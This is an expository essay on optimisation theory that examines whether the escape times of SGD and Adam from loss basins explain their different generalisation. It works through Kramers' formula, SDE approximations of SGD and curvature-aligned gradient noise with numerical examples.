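# Escape times of SGD and Adam from loss basins, and whether they explain differences in generalisation

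## SGD, Adam, and the argument from escape times

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so that the function's outputs fit a set of examples, and the optimiser is the procedure for adjusting them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest optimiser in common use. Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) is the best-known optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.

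In the late 2010s researchers found that Adam trained image networks faster than SGD, but the networks often made more errors on new images. One line of theory attributes this difference in errors to escape times. An optimiser's steps are noisy, and the noise can carry it out of one valley of the training loss and into another; the escape time is how long that takes. If SGD escapes steep valleys faster than Adam does, it should end up in gentler ones, and there is some evidence that networks in gentle valleys do better on new data.

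### The training loss as a surface

Write $\theta$ for the list of all the parameters and $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the penalty on training example $i$. The training loss is the average penalty over the $n$ training examples,

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta).$$

A network generalises well when its test error, the share of wrong answers on examples kept out of training, is low. An optimiser works only on the training loss, but the goal of training is a low test error. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, puts this mismatch first. The mismatch matters most for networks with more parameters than training examples, because many settings of $\theta$ then fit the training data equally well. Two optimisers can therefore reach the same training loss at different settings with different test errors.

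If there were only two parameters, $L$ would be a landscape over a plane, with the loss as its height. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction of steepest rise. At a minimum the gradient is zero and the loss rises in every direction. At a saddle the gradient is also zero, but the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, as $x^2-y^2$ does at the origin. The basin of a minimum is the set of parameter values from which noise-free descent leads to that minimum. The lowest point on the basin's edge is a saddle, and the path out that climbs least passes through it. The barrier height $\Delta L$ is the loss at that saddle minus the loss at the minimum.

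The Hessian, written $H$, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues give the curvature in a set of perpendicular directions. All are positive at an ordinary minimum; a saddle has some of each sign. Close to a minimum $\theta^*$,

$$L(\theta)\approx L(\theta^*)+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta^*),$$

so a move of length $x$ along a direction with curvature $h$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12hx^2$. Sharp minima have large curvature and flat minima small curvature. Take two basins, one with curvature 10 and one with curvature 1, both with a barrier height of 0.05. The parabola reaches that height 0.1 away from the sharp minimum and 0.32 away from the flat one. (A real basin bends over before its saddle, so these widths are rough.)

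Networks have millions of such directions or more, and the curvature across them is very uneven. In their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) report that the Hessian of a trained network typically has a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. They also think connected wide valleys describe the landscape better than separate bowls do, because low-loss paths join minima found by different training runs. The bowl with a rim, on which every escape-time formula depends, is therefore an idealisation.

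### How SGD and Adam step

Computing the full gradient $\nabla L$ takes a pass over the whole training set, so optimisers estimate it from a batch, a small random sample of examples. The error in this estimate at step $t$ is the gradient noise, $g_t-\nabla L$, where $g_t$ is the batch gradient. Its typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so a batch of 100 gives noise a tenth as large as a single example does.

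SGD moves against the batch gradient, scaled by a learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t}=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,g_t.$$

In the parabola of curvature 10, the gradient at distance $x$ from the minimum is $10x$, so one step with $\eta=0.1$ and no noise lands exactly on the minimum from any starting point. In the parabola of curvature 1, such a step covers a tenth of the distance. Adding noise repeatedly moves the parameters off the minimum, and the gradient moves them back.

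Most people who train with SGD add momentum. PyTorch's *SGD*, the documentation page for the version in a widely used software library, gives the rule as

$$b_t=\mu\,b_{t-1}+g_t,\qquad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,b_t,$$

with $\eta=0.1$ and $\mu=0.9$ as example values. Here $b_t$ is a decaying sum of past gradients. If the gradient holds steady at $g$, the sum climbs to $g/(1-\mu)=10g$, so these settings eventually move the parameters as far per step as plain SGD would at a learning rate of 1. A learning rate for SGD with momentum is therefore not comparable with one for plain SGD until someone has put this factor in.

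Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter. With all operations taken coordinate by coordinate, the rule is

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2.$$

Adam then rescales each of the two averages and uses the results to take its step:

$$\hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t},\qquad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t},\qquad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

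Kingma and Ba's defaults are $\eta=0.001$, $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.999$ and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$.

The average $m_t$ estimates the gradient from roughly the last ten steps, over which the noise from different batches partly cancels. The average $v_t$ estimates the gradient's typical squared size from roughly the last thousand steps. Both start at zero and so are too small at first. Dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ corrects this; without the correction, Adam's first step would be about three times as long. The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero.

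Adam's adaptive scaling divides each coordinate's step by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, where $v_t$ is a running average of squared gradients. The average of a squared gradient equals its squared mean plus its variance, and the mean is nearly zero close to a minimum. There $v_t$ reflects almost entirely the variance of the gradient noise, so the divisor is roughly the size of the noise in that coordinate. Both versions of the escape-time argument against Adam start from this fact.

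The table gives the typical step in two example coordinates, A with gradients of size 1 and B with gradients of size 0.001, first when the gradient is steady and then when it is noise with mean zero.

| Gradient | Coordinate | Size | SGD step ($\eta=0.1$) | Adam step ($\eta=0.001$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Steady | B | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Pure noise | A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.00023 |
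| Pure noise | B | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00023 |

SGD's steps differ by a factor of a thousand between the coordinates, while Adam's are the same size. Multiplying every gradient in a coordinate by $c$ multiplies both $\hat m_t$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ by $c$, so their ratio, which sets Adam's step, does not change. SGD needs 10,000 steps to travel a distance of 1 in coordinate B and Adam needs 1,000, which is a good part of why Adam trains quickly when gradients vary a lot in size. In the noisy rows, Adam's steps shrink to 0.23 of their steady length because the ten-step average cancels much of the noise. Kingma and Ba consider this an advantage because it automatically shortens the steps near an optimum.

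In the noisy rows, which are the ones that matter for escape, SGD's noise is a thousand times stronger along A than along B, while Adam's is equally strong along both. If the noisy directions are also the steep ones, SGD's noise is strongest in the directions where a sharp basin is narrowest, and Adam's scaling removes most of that advantage in escaping.

### The observation

Much of the search for an explanation began with a comparison by Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*. They trained one image network and three language networks with SGD, SGD with momentum and three adaptive methods, including Adam, all tuned in the same way. The adaptive methods often improved faster early on the training data, then levelled off on held-out data. SGD performed best on all four tasks, by margins ranging from about two points of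 test error on images to almost nothing on one of the parsing tasks.

This finding dates from the late 2010s and concerns networks that are small by current standards. Most large models are now trained with *Adam* or its relatives, and *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) notes that people rarely use SGD directly any more. On image networks, however, *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) again finds that SGD with momentum reaches flatter minima and a smaller gap between training and test performance than AdamW, a variant of Adam that shrinks the parameters a little at each step, without applying the adaptive scaling to that shrinkage.

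Wilson and colleagues also constructed a problem on which the two kinds of optimiser reach different solutions and escape plays no role. It is a linear classifier, fitted by least squares, with labels of $+1$ and $-1$ and more features than examples. The first feature equals the label, the next two always equal 1, and every other feature is non-zero for only one training example. Suppose the training set has more positive than negative examples. Starting from zero, SGD converges to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, which classifies every new example correctly. Adam converges to a solution whose non-zero weights all have the same size $\tau$. Only the first three features affect its score on a new example with label $y$, which is $\tau(y+2)$. This score is positive for either label, so Adam's classifier labels every new example positive.

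The loss in this problem is convex, so its minima form one connected set and there are no barriers between them. Adam and SGD can therefore differ in test error simply because they move in different directions, and a gap between them is not by itself evidence about escape.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument from escape times has five premises.

1. An optimiser settles in a basin of the training loss and leaves it through gradient noise.
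2. It leaves sharp basins sooner than flat ones.
3. Adam's adaptive scaling makes it slower to leave a basin than SGD, or less selective between sharp and flat basins.
4. SGD therefore ends in flatter minima than Adam within a normal training run.
5. Flatter minima generalise better.

The conclusion is that SGD generalises better than Adam.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2020) assert the "slower" form of premise 3 in *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning*, namely that Adam takes longer than SGD to escape the same basin. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) assert the "less selective" form in *Adaptive Inertia*, namely that Adam's escape time depends less strongly on the basin's curvature than SGD's does. They object that the "slower" form does not explain why Adam trains faster.

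Adam could escape basins more slowly than SGD without spending a smaller share of its time in flat ones in the long run, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose, with invented figures, that SGD stays an average of 100 steps in a sharp basin and 900 in a flat one, and moves between the two indefinitely. It spends 90% of its time in the flat basin. If Adam took ten times as long to leave each basin, it would also spend 90% of its time in the flat one. The difference would matter only in a short run. If both started in the sharp basin and ran for 500 steps, Adam would probably still be there, while SGD would almost certainly have left at least once. If Adam instead stayed an average of 100 steps in the sharp basin and 300 in the flat one, it would be no slower than SGD to leave either, but it would spend only 75% of its time in the flat basin, however long the run lasted.

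So the "slower" form supports premise 4 only if a normal run is long enough for SGD to escape sharp basins but too short for Adam to do so. The "less selective" form also needs a run long enough for escapes to happen, but it sets no upper limit on the run's length. If every escape time is far longer than training, both optimisers stay in the basin they first fell into, and premise 3 makes no difference in either form.

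The argument also needs "flat" to mean the same thing from premise 2 through premise 5, but the papers measure it differently. Xie and colleagues use curvature, the Hessian eigenvalue along the direction of escape. Zhou and colleagues use a generalised volume of the basin, because some minima in asymmetric valleys, which are steep in some directions and gentle in others, generalise well even though their largest curvature is high. The two measures agree for the pair of basins with curvatures 10 and 1, because with equal barriers the steeper basin is also narrower. In an asymmetric valley they can disagree, and then a correlation between low curvature and low test error does not support a theorem about volume.

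## What an escape time is, and the classical result for uniform noise

Premises 2 and 3 both compare escape times, so testing them requires an exact definition of escape time and a way to calculate it. The classical calculation is from Hendrik Kramers, who in 1940 modelled chemical reactions by working out how long random molecular motion takes to carry a particle out of a well. He assumed that the noise has the same strength everywhere and in every direction. Gradient noise is stronger in steep directions, but the Gaussian escape formulas for SGD and Adam adapt his derivation. The uniform case also separates the direct effect of curvature on escape time from its effect through the noise.

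### Escape times and why they are nearly memoryless

Suppose an optimiser starts somewhere inside a basin $V$. Its escape time is the first moment at which it is outside:

$$\tau=\min\{t:\theta_t\notin V\}.$$

Different runs draw different batches, so $\tau$ varies between runs. The mean escape time $\bar\tau$ is its average over the noise. Much of the literature calls $\tau$ a first exit time and uses "hitting time" for the first arrival at a chosen target, such as a small ball around the lowest minimum.

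In a deep basin the influence of the starting point dies out long before the optimiser leaves. On a parabola of curvature $h$ this takes a few multiples of $1/(\eta h)$ steps, and at $\eta=0.1$ that unit is one step for curvature 10 and ten steps for curvature 1. If escape typically takes 100,000 steps, a run amounts to thousands of nearly independent attempts, each with the same small chance $p$ of success. The chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$. Escape times from a deep basin therefore follow an exponential law:

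$$P(\tau>t)\approx e^{-t/\bar\tau}.$$

About 37% of runs are still in the basin after the mean escape time $\bar\tau$, and 5% are still there after $3\bar\tau$. Another 5% leave before $\bar\tau/20$. The distribution is memoryless, so an optimiser that has already spent $\bar\tau$ in the basin will stay for another $\bar\tau$ on average. The mean therefore determines the whole distribution, but a single run gives a very poor estimate of the mean.

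In *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) rely on this law to measure escape rates. They simulate each escape 100 times and fit an exponential distribution to the escape times, which leaves an uncertainty of about 20% either way in each estimated rate.

Galatolo and Chrétien (2026), in *Distribution of hitting times for dissipative random dynamical systems*, prove a law of this kind for discrete steps in idealised models of SGD with a fixed amount of noise. They study the time the parameters take to first enter a small ball. As the ball shrinks, the distribution of this hitting time becomes exponential, with a mean equal to one over the long-run share of time spent in the ball. The result concerns arrival at a small target rather than departure from a basin. They also note that hitting times can be far longer in systems that forget their past slowly,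 so the exponential law depends on fast forgetting.

### SGD as a stochastic differential equation

Kramers' calculation applies to motion in continuous time, but SGD moves in steps. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) approximates SGD with a continuous process that has the same average movement and noise covariance.

Let $C$ be the noise covariance of the batch gradient. One SGD step moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L$ on average and adds noise with covariance $\eta^2C$. Now measure time as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so that one unit of time contains $1/\eta$ steps. Over that unit the noise covariance adds up to $\eta^2C/\eta=\eta C$. The matching stochastic differential equation (SDE) is

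$$d\theta=-\nabla L(\theta)\,dt+\sqrt{2D}\,dW,\qquad D=\tfrac12\eta C,$$

where $W$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose displacement over an interval $dt$ is Gaussian with variance $dt$. The noise strength $D$ plays the part of temperature in physics. Raising the learning rate increases it, and enlarging the batch reduces it, because $C$ is inversely proportional to the batch size.

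With uniform noise, $D$ is a single number. Gradient descent with added Gaussian noise of fixed size, known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, fits this description exactly. In the two-basin example, suppose a single example's gradient has noise variance 10. A batch of 100 then gives $C=0.1$, and a learning rate of 0.1 gives $D=0.005$.

### Kramers' formula, step by step

Suppose a loss with one parameter has a minimum at $a$ with curvature $h_a$ and a local maximum at $b$ with curvature $h_b<0$, which is the one-dimensional version of a saddle. The barrier height is $\Delta L=L(b)-L(a)$. Suppose also that the well around $a$ contains a very large number of copies of the optimiser, with density $P(\theta)$. The escape rate is the number of copies that cross $b$ per unit of time, divided by the number in the well. The mean escape time is the inverse of this rate.

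The net flow of copies past a point, called the flux, has a part due to the gradient and a part due to the noise:

$$J=-L'(\theta)\,P-D\,\frac{dP}{d\theta}.$$

The gradient carries copies downhill, and the noise spreads them from crowded places to sparse ones.

**The probability inside the well.** When $\Delta L$ is much larger than $D$, escapes are rare and the copies in the well settle into a distribution with almost no net flow. Setting $J=0$ gives $P(\theta)=P(a)\,e^{-(L(\theta)-L(a))/D}$. Close to the minimum the loss is $L(a)+\tfrac12h_a(\theta-a)^2$, so this is a bell curve with variance $D/h_a$, and the area under it is

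$$N=P(a)\sqrt{\frac{2\pi D}{h_a}}.$$

**The flux over the barrier.** A small steady leak remains, and it is the same at every point along the way out because copies do not pile up there. Multiplying the expression for $J$ by $e^{L/D}/D$ turns its right-hand side into a single derivative:

$$\frac{J}{D}\,e^{L(\theta)/D}=-\frac{d}{d\theta}\!\left(e^{L(\theta)/D}P(\theta)\right).$$

Integrate both sides from $a$ to a point $c$ beyond the hilltop, and remove copies once they get there, so that $P(c)=0$. This leaves

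$$\frac{J}{D}\int_a^c e^{L(\theta)/D}\,d\theta=e^{L(a)/D}P(a).$$

Nearly all of the integral comes from the neighbourhood of the hilltop, where the loss is highest. There $L\approx L(b)-\tfrac12|h_b|(\theta-b)^2$, so the integral is $e^{L(b)/D}\sqrt{2\pi D/|h_b|}$ and

$$J=D\,P(a)\sqrt{\frac{|h_b|}{2\pi D}}\;e^{-\Delta L/D}.$$

**Their ratio.** Dividing $N$ by $J$ cancels $P(a)$ and every factor of $D$ outside the exponential:

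$$\bar\tau=\frac{N}{J}=\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{h_a|h_b|}}\;e^{\Delta L/D}.$$

The escape time depends exponentially on the barrier height, but on the curvature of the minimum only through a square root. The square root comes from the first step of the derivation. A sharp well is narrow, so it holds fewer copies for the same density at the bottom, and the same outflow empties it sooner.

The derivation counts a copy as escaped once it is well past the hilltop. At the hilltop, the noise is as likely to push a copy back as over, so on average a copy first reaches the hilltop in half this time. The factor of a half is the same for every basin, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

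The result assumes that the loss is approximately a parabola near the minimum and near the saddle, that the copies in the well are close to equilibrium, and that the noise is weak compared with the barrier. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama give $\Delta L/D>6$ as a rule of thumb for the last condition.

In the two-basin example $\Delta L/D$ is 10. Let the saddle between the basins have curvature $-10$. Then

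$$\bar\tau_{\text{sharp}}=\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{10\times10}}\,e^{10}\approx14{,}000,\qquad \bar\tau_{\text{flat}}=\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{1\times10}}\,e^{10}\approx44{,}000.$$

At a learning rate of 0.1, these times are about 140,000 and 440,000 steps. A tenfold difference in curvature changes the escape time by a factor of only $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2. Doubling the barrier height or halving $D$ multiplies it by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Under uniform noise, escape time therefore depends much more on barrier height than on curvature. If SGD has a strong preference for flat minima, it must come from higher barriers around them or from non-uniform noise.

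With many parameters the exponential stays the same and the factor in front changes to

$$\bar\tau=\frac{2\pi}{|h_{b}|}\sqrt{\frac{-\det H_b}{\det H_a}}\;e^{\Delta L/D},$$

where $H_a$ and $H_b$ are the Hessians at the minimum and the saddle, and $h_b$ is now the saddle's one negative eigenvalue. The determinants compare the width of the basin with the width of the pass in all the other directions: a pass that is narrow compared with the basin lets fewer copies through. If those other curvatures are the same at both points, they cancel and the one-dimensional formula returns. Where a basin has several passes, their escape rates add, so two equal passes halve the escape time.

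Xie, Sato and Sugiyama tested the uniform-noise formula by simulating gradient descent with added Gaussian noise, both on a standard test function with known saddles and on small neural networks. They rescaled the landscape to multiply every curvature by $k$. Kramers' formula then makes the escape rate proportional to $k$, because $k$ multiplies both $h_a$ and $|h_b|$, and the simulations matched this. The logarithm of the rate was also linear in $1/D$, as the formula predicts. They did not locate saddles for the networks, and instead counted a run as escaped when some parameter had moved more than 0.05 from its starting value, a threshold they rescaled along with the landscape. Those runs measure how long the optimiser takes to leave a box around its starting point, which is weaker evidence about crossing a barrier.

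### The long-run share of time, and what a finite run reaches

A mean escape time also determines how much time the optimiser spends in each basin if it runs for long enough. Take two basins with one path between them. In the long run as many copies must cross from the sharp basin to the flat one as cross back, or the shares would still be changing. If $\pi_s$ and $\pi_f$ are the shares of copies in the sharp and flat basins, balance requires

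$$\frac{\pi_s}{\bar\tau_s}=\frac{\pi_f}{\bar\tau_f},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \pi_f=\frac{\bar\tau_f}{\bar\tau_s+\bar\tau_f}.$$

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama prove this and treat the long-run share as the probability that training ends in a given basin. In the example the flat basin gets 76% and the sharp one 24%. (With more than two basins, the share also depends on how often the optimiser enters each.)

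A real run ends after a fixed number of steps, and treating the two as the same thing assumes that it lasts several times longer than the escapes. Because escape is memoryless, the chance of being in the flat basin approaches its long-run value exponentially. For a run that starts in the sharp basin it is

$$\pi_f\left(1-e^{-t\,(1/\bar\tau_s+1/\bar\tau_f)}\right).$$

The table gives the result for the two-basin example with uniform noise.

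| Steps at $\eta=0.1$ | Chance of ending in the flat basin, starting in the sharp one | Chance of ending in the flat basin, starting in the flat one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 47% | 85% |
| 500,000 | 75% | 76% |

Training on 50,000 images for 200 passes with batches of 100 takes 100,000 steps. The outcome of a run that long still depends heavily on the starting basin, and the outcome of a 10,000-step run depends almost entirely on it.

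The formula assumes a constant learning rate, but most training runs reduce it over time. In the example, a tenfold cut reduces $D$ to 0.0005 and raises the exponent from 10 to 100, so in practice no run will cross afterwards. The optimiser then stays in whichever basin it occupied at the cut. *Optimization Hyper-parameter Laws for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the classical escape law does not apply directly under a schedule, because the SDE changes over time, and uses a different approximation.

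### Escape speed and selectivity

Escape speed is how soon an optimiser leaves one given basin. Selectivity is how much longer it stays in a flat basin than in a sharp one, that is, $\bar\tau_f/\bar\tau_s$. Premise 3 in its "slower" form is a claim about speed, and in its "less selective" form a claim about selectivity. If the saddle has the same curvature seen from both sides, Kramers' formula gives

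$$\frac{\bar\tau_f}{\bar\tau_s}=\sqrt{\frac{h_s}{h_f}}\;e^{(\Delta L_f-\Delta L_s)/D},$$

where the subscripts mark the flat and sharp basins. When the barriers are equal, $D$ drops out. More noise then makes the optimiser faster in both basins and leaves its selectivity alone. When the flat basin has the higher barrier, more noise makes the optimiser faster and less selective.

The next table works this out for $D=0.005$ and $D=0.008$. The increase in $D$ corresponds to cutting the batch size from 100 to about 63 at the same learning rate. The sharp basin's barrier is 0.05 throughout.

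| Flat basin's barrier | $D$ | $\bar\tau$ in the sharp basin | $\bar\tau$ in the flat basin | Selectivity | Long-run share in the flat basin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 14,000 | 44,000 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 0.008 | 330 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 0.06 | 0.005 | 14,000 | 320,000 | 23 | 96% |
| 0.06 | 0.008 | 330 | 3,600 | 11 | 92% |

In the last two rows, the noisier optimiser escapes the sharp basin more than 40 times sooner but is half as selective. After a short run from the sharp basin, it would still be more likely than the other optimiser to have reached the flat basin.

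### How far the SDE can be trusted

Kramers' formula describes the SDE, and the guarantee that the SDE approximates SGD covers only a limited stretch of time. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) state this guarantee in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*. For a fixed length of time $T$ and any sufficiently smooth statistic of the parameters, the average under SGD at step $k$ and the average under the SDE at time $\eta k$ differ by at most a constant times $\eta$, for every step up to $T/\eta$. But $D$ is proportional to $\eta$, so the mean escape time grows exponentially in $1/\eta$ and eventually exceeds $T$, which stays fixed as $\eta$ shrinks. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to the mean escape time when $\eta$ is small, even though its error bound is tightest there.

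Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* that SDE results do not give the global convergence time of actual, discrete SGD.

Longer guarantees for SDE approximations exist, but they still cover far less than an exponential escape time. *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent* (2022) covers a time of order $\log(1/\eta)$, which is of order $\log(1/\eta)/\eta$ steps, for general non-convex losses. *Why (and When) Does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?* (2023) uses a different SDE that holds for about $1/\eta^2$ steps near a connected set of minima. At $\eta=0.1$, with the unknown constants set to 1, these guarantees cover about 23 and 100 steps, while escape from the sharp basin in the example takes 140,000.

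The size of SGD's steps causes a separate error in the SDE approximation. On a parabola of curvature $h$, the SDE settles to a variance of $D/h$. Ozgul, Herman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* that SGD settles to a larger variance, $\frac{D/h}{1-\eta h/2}$. In the flat basin of the example, SGD's variance is 5% larger than the SDE's. In the sharp basin, where $\eta h=1$, it is twice as large.

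Doubling the variance makes escape much faster. If the sharp parabola is cut off on one side at height 0.05, the edge is 0.1 from the minimum. A noise-free step from anywhere in this parabola lands exactly on the minimum, so SGD's position after each step is that step's noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.032. The edge is 3.2 standard deviations away, and SGD crosses it after about 1,300 steps on average, compared with about 13,000 for the SDE on the same cut-off parabola. The escape times in the two-basin example come from a formula, and SGD itself with these settings would leave the sharp basin considerably sooner than those times suggest.

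The Gaussian form of the noise is another assumption. *Exponential escape efficiency of SGD from sharp minima in non-stationary regime* (2021) derives exponential escape without assuming that the optimiser has reached equilibrium, but it calls the Gaussian model heuristic and its quantitative accuracy an open problem.

The most modest of several replies is that nobody should expect precise times from an SDE. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) acknowledges that the approximation can fail at large step sizes and defends SDEs mainly as simplifications that help intuition. This is reasonable for explaining a tendency, but it is less helpful for an argument that depends on whether an escape takes more or fewer steps than a training run.

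In a second, experimental reply, Li and colleagues built a variant of SGD that converges to the SDE with $\eta$ at its real value as a setting $l$ grows. Each step combines the gradients of two batches, one with a weight above 1 and the other with a negative weight, which preserves the average gradient and multiplies the noise covariance by $l$. The variant also divides the learning rate by $l$. They trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, the accuracy curves for values of $l$ from 1 (ordinary SGD) to 32 nearly coincided. With batches of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, the curves for larger $l$ settled on one that differed from SGD's.

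In another of their experiments, full-batch gradient descent reached 75.5% test accuracy, SGD reached 89.4%, and full-batch gradient descent with added Gaussian noise that had the same covariance as SGD's noise reached 89.3%.

So the SDE tracks SGD's accuracy well at ordinary batch sizes, but this is weaker evidence about escapes. If the network crossed no barriers during those runs, SGD and the SDE could have the same accuracy curve and still differ widely in how long they would take to cross one.

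### Results for SGD in discrete steps

The most substantial reply is to prove the exponential law for SGD directly. *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent* (2017) had shown that in the SDE model the optimiser stays near a local minimum for about $e^{c/\eta}$ steps, for some constant $c$. Azizian and colleagues obtain the same kind of dependence without an SDE. They study SGD with a constant learning rate and noise whose tails are no heavier than Gaussian, and they bound the mean number of steps until it first comes close to the global minimum:

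$$e^{(E-\varepsilon)/\eta}\;\le\;\text{mean hitting time}\;\le\;e^{(E+\varepsilon)/\eta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like if $\eta$ is small enough. The value of $E$ depends on the starting point, the landscape and the noise.

The method is large-deviation theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. It assigns each path through parameter space a number $S$, called its action, and the probability that SGD follows the path is about $e^{-S/\eta}$. Paths that go downhill along the gradient have zero action. With uniform Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the smallest action for climbing from a minimum to a neighbouring saddle is $2\Delta L/\sigma^2$, so the escape time is about $e^{2\Delta L/(\eta\sigma^2)}$. Since $D=\eta\sigma^2/2$, this equals $e^{\Delta L/D}$, the exponential in Kramers' formula.

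Azizian and colleagues illustrate this with a two-parameter landscape that has three minima. SGD starts near the middle one, with the global minimum on one side and a trap deeper than the starting basin on the other. Some runs fall into the trap before reaching the global minimum, and the time they take to climb out determines the mean time to reach it. They ran SGD 500 times at each of several learning rates. The logarithm of the time was close to linear in $1/\eta$, and a line with the theoretical slope had an $R^2$ of 0.97, compared with 0.99 for the best-fitting line.

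This shows that the exponential dependence on barrier height is not an artefact of the SDE, at least for small learning rates. The theorem does not determine the factor in front of the exponential, which contains the whole effect of curvature in Kramers' formula. A factor such as $\sqrt{10}$ does not grow with $1/\eta$, so it is absorbed into $\varepsilon$. The theorem also concerns the time to reach the lowest minimum, which need not be flat. $E$ is zero when every local minimum is global, as in some very wide networks, so the exponential delay occurs only when there are barriers to cross.

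The theorem requires the noise at each point to be bounded, which excludes Gaussian noise. Ozgul and colleagues give a lower bound for Gaussian noise with variance 1 in one dimension. If SGD starts at a local minimum and the part of the well below height $b$ contains no other critical point, then for all small enough learning rates $\eta$, the mean number of steps before SGD leaves that part of the well is at least $e^{b/\eta}$.

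The proof tracks the quantity $e^{(L(\theta)-L(a))/\eta}$, which equals 1 at the minimum and $e^{b/\eta}$ at the edge of the basin. Its average can rise by at most a constant times $\eta$ per step, so an exit becomes likely only after a number of steps exponential in $b/\eta$. Kramers' formula for the same noise has $2b/\eta$ in the exponent, so the bound proves that escape is exponentially slow but does not give the exact rate.

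Ozgul and colleagues then apply the bound to losses that are a sum of identical one-parameter terms, each with a false minimum. To get close to the global minimum, a fixed learning rate must be inversely proportional to the number of parameters, and the time needed then grows exponentially with that number. They also prove that a suitable decaying learning rate needs only polynomially many steps on a class of losses that split into small independent blocks. The large learning rate in the early steps lets the optimiser cross barriers quickly, and the smaller rate in later steps lets it settle into the basin it has reached.

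That result assumes, without proof, that SGD mixes about as fast as the corresponding SDE. The loss of a neural network also does not split into independent blocks. Even so, an escape time computed at one fixed learning rate, particularly the small one at the end of training, can be exponentially longer than the time a run with a learning-rate schedule needs to get past the same barriers.

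## Gradient noise that follows curvature

Under uniform noise, SGD in the two-basin example stays only 3.2 times longer in the flat basin than in the sharp one. Gradient noise in neural networks is far from uniform, however. It is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, and near a minimum its covariance is roughly the Hessian divided by the batch size $B$:

$$C\approx\frac{H}{B}.$$

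When gradient noise follows curvature, Kramers' calculation gives an exponential preference for flat basins instead of a square-root one. Premise 2, that SGD leaves sharp basins sooner than flat ones, depends mainly on this result.

### From per-example gradients to the Hessian

Write $g_i=\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$ for the gradient of the penalty on example $i$. If SGD draws its $B$ examples independently, the covariance of the batch gradient is exactly

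$$C=\frac1B\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_ig_i^{\top}-\nabla L\,\nabla L^{\top}\right].$$

The first step from here to $H/B$ is to drop $\nabla L\,\nabla L^{\top}$. This introduces no error at a minimum of the loss, where the mean gradient is zero, and little error nearby. Early in training, when the gradients of different examples largely agree, it can be a bad approximation. The remaining average of $g_ig_i^{\top}$ is the empirical Fisher matrix.

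The next step replaces the empirical Fisher matrix with the Fisher information matrix. This makes sense only if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, as with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Both matrices average the same product of gradients, but the empirical Fisher matrix uses the training labels, while the Fisher information matrix uses labels drawn at random from the network's predicted probabilities. The two agree if the training labels occur with the frequencies that the network predicts.

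The last step is a piece of calculus. Differentiating $\ell=-\log p$ twice gives

$$\nabla^2\ell=\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^{\top}-\frac{\nabla^2p}{p}.$$

Averaging over labels drawn from the network's probabilities weights each label by its $p$, so the last term becomes $\sum_y\nabla^2p=\nabla^2 1=0$. The Fisher information therefore equals the average Hessian over these labels. It also equals the Hessian of the training loss if the training labels match the predictions.

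*The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) justifies this chain near the "true parameter", where the network reproduces the real distribution of labels, and assumes a training set large enough for its averages to match those of the whole population. The noise can be much weaker than $H/B$ when a network has fitted its training set almost perfectly. Suppose a classifier with a single output score gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on every training example. With respect to that score, the squared gradient is $0.01^2=0.0001$ and the second derivative is $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$, so the noise is about a hundred times weaker than $H/B$. If 1% of the labels contradicted the network, as its probabilities imply they should, the average squared gradient would be $0.99\times0.0001+0.01\times0.9801=0.0099$. This equals the second derivative, so the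 relation would hold exactly.

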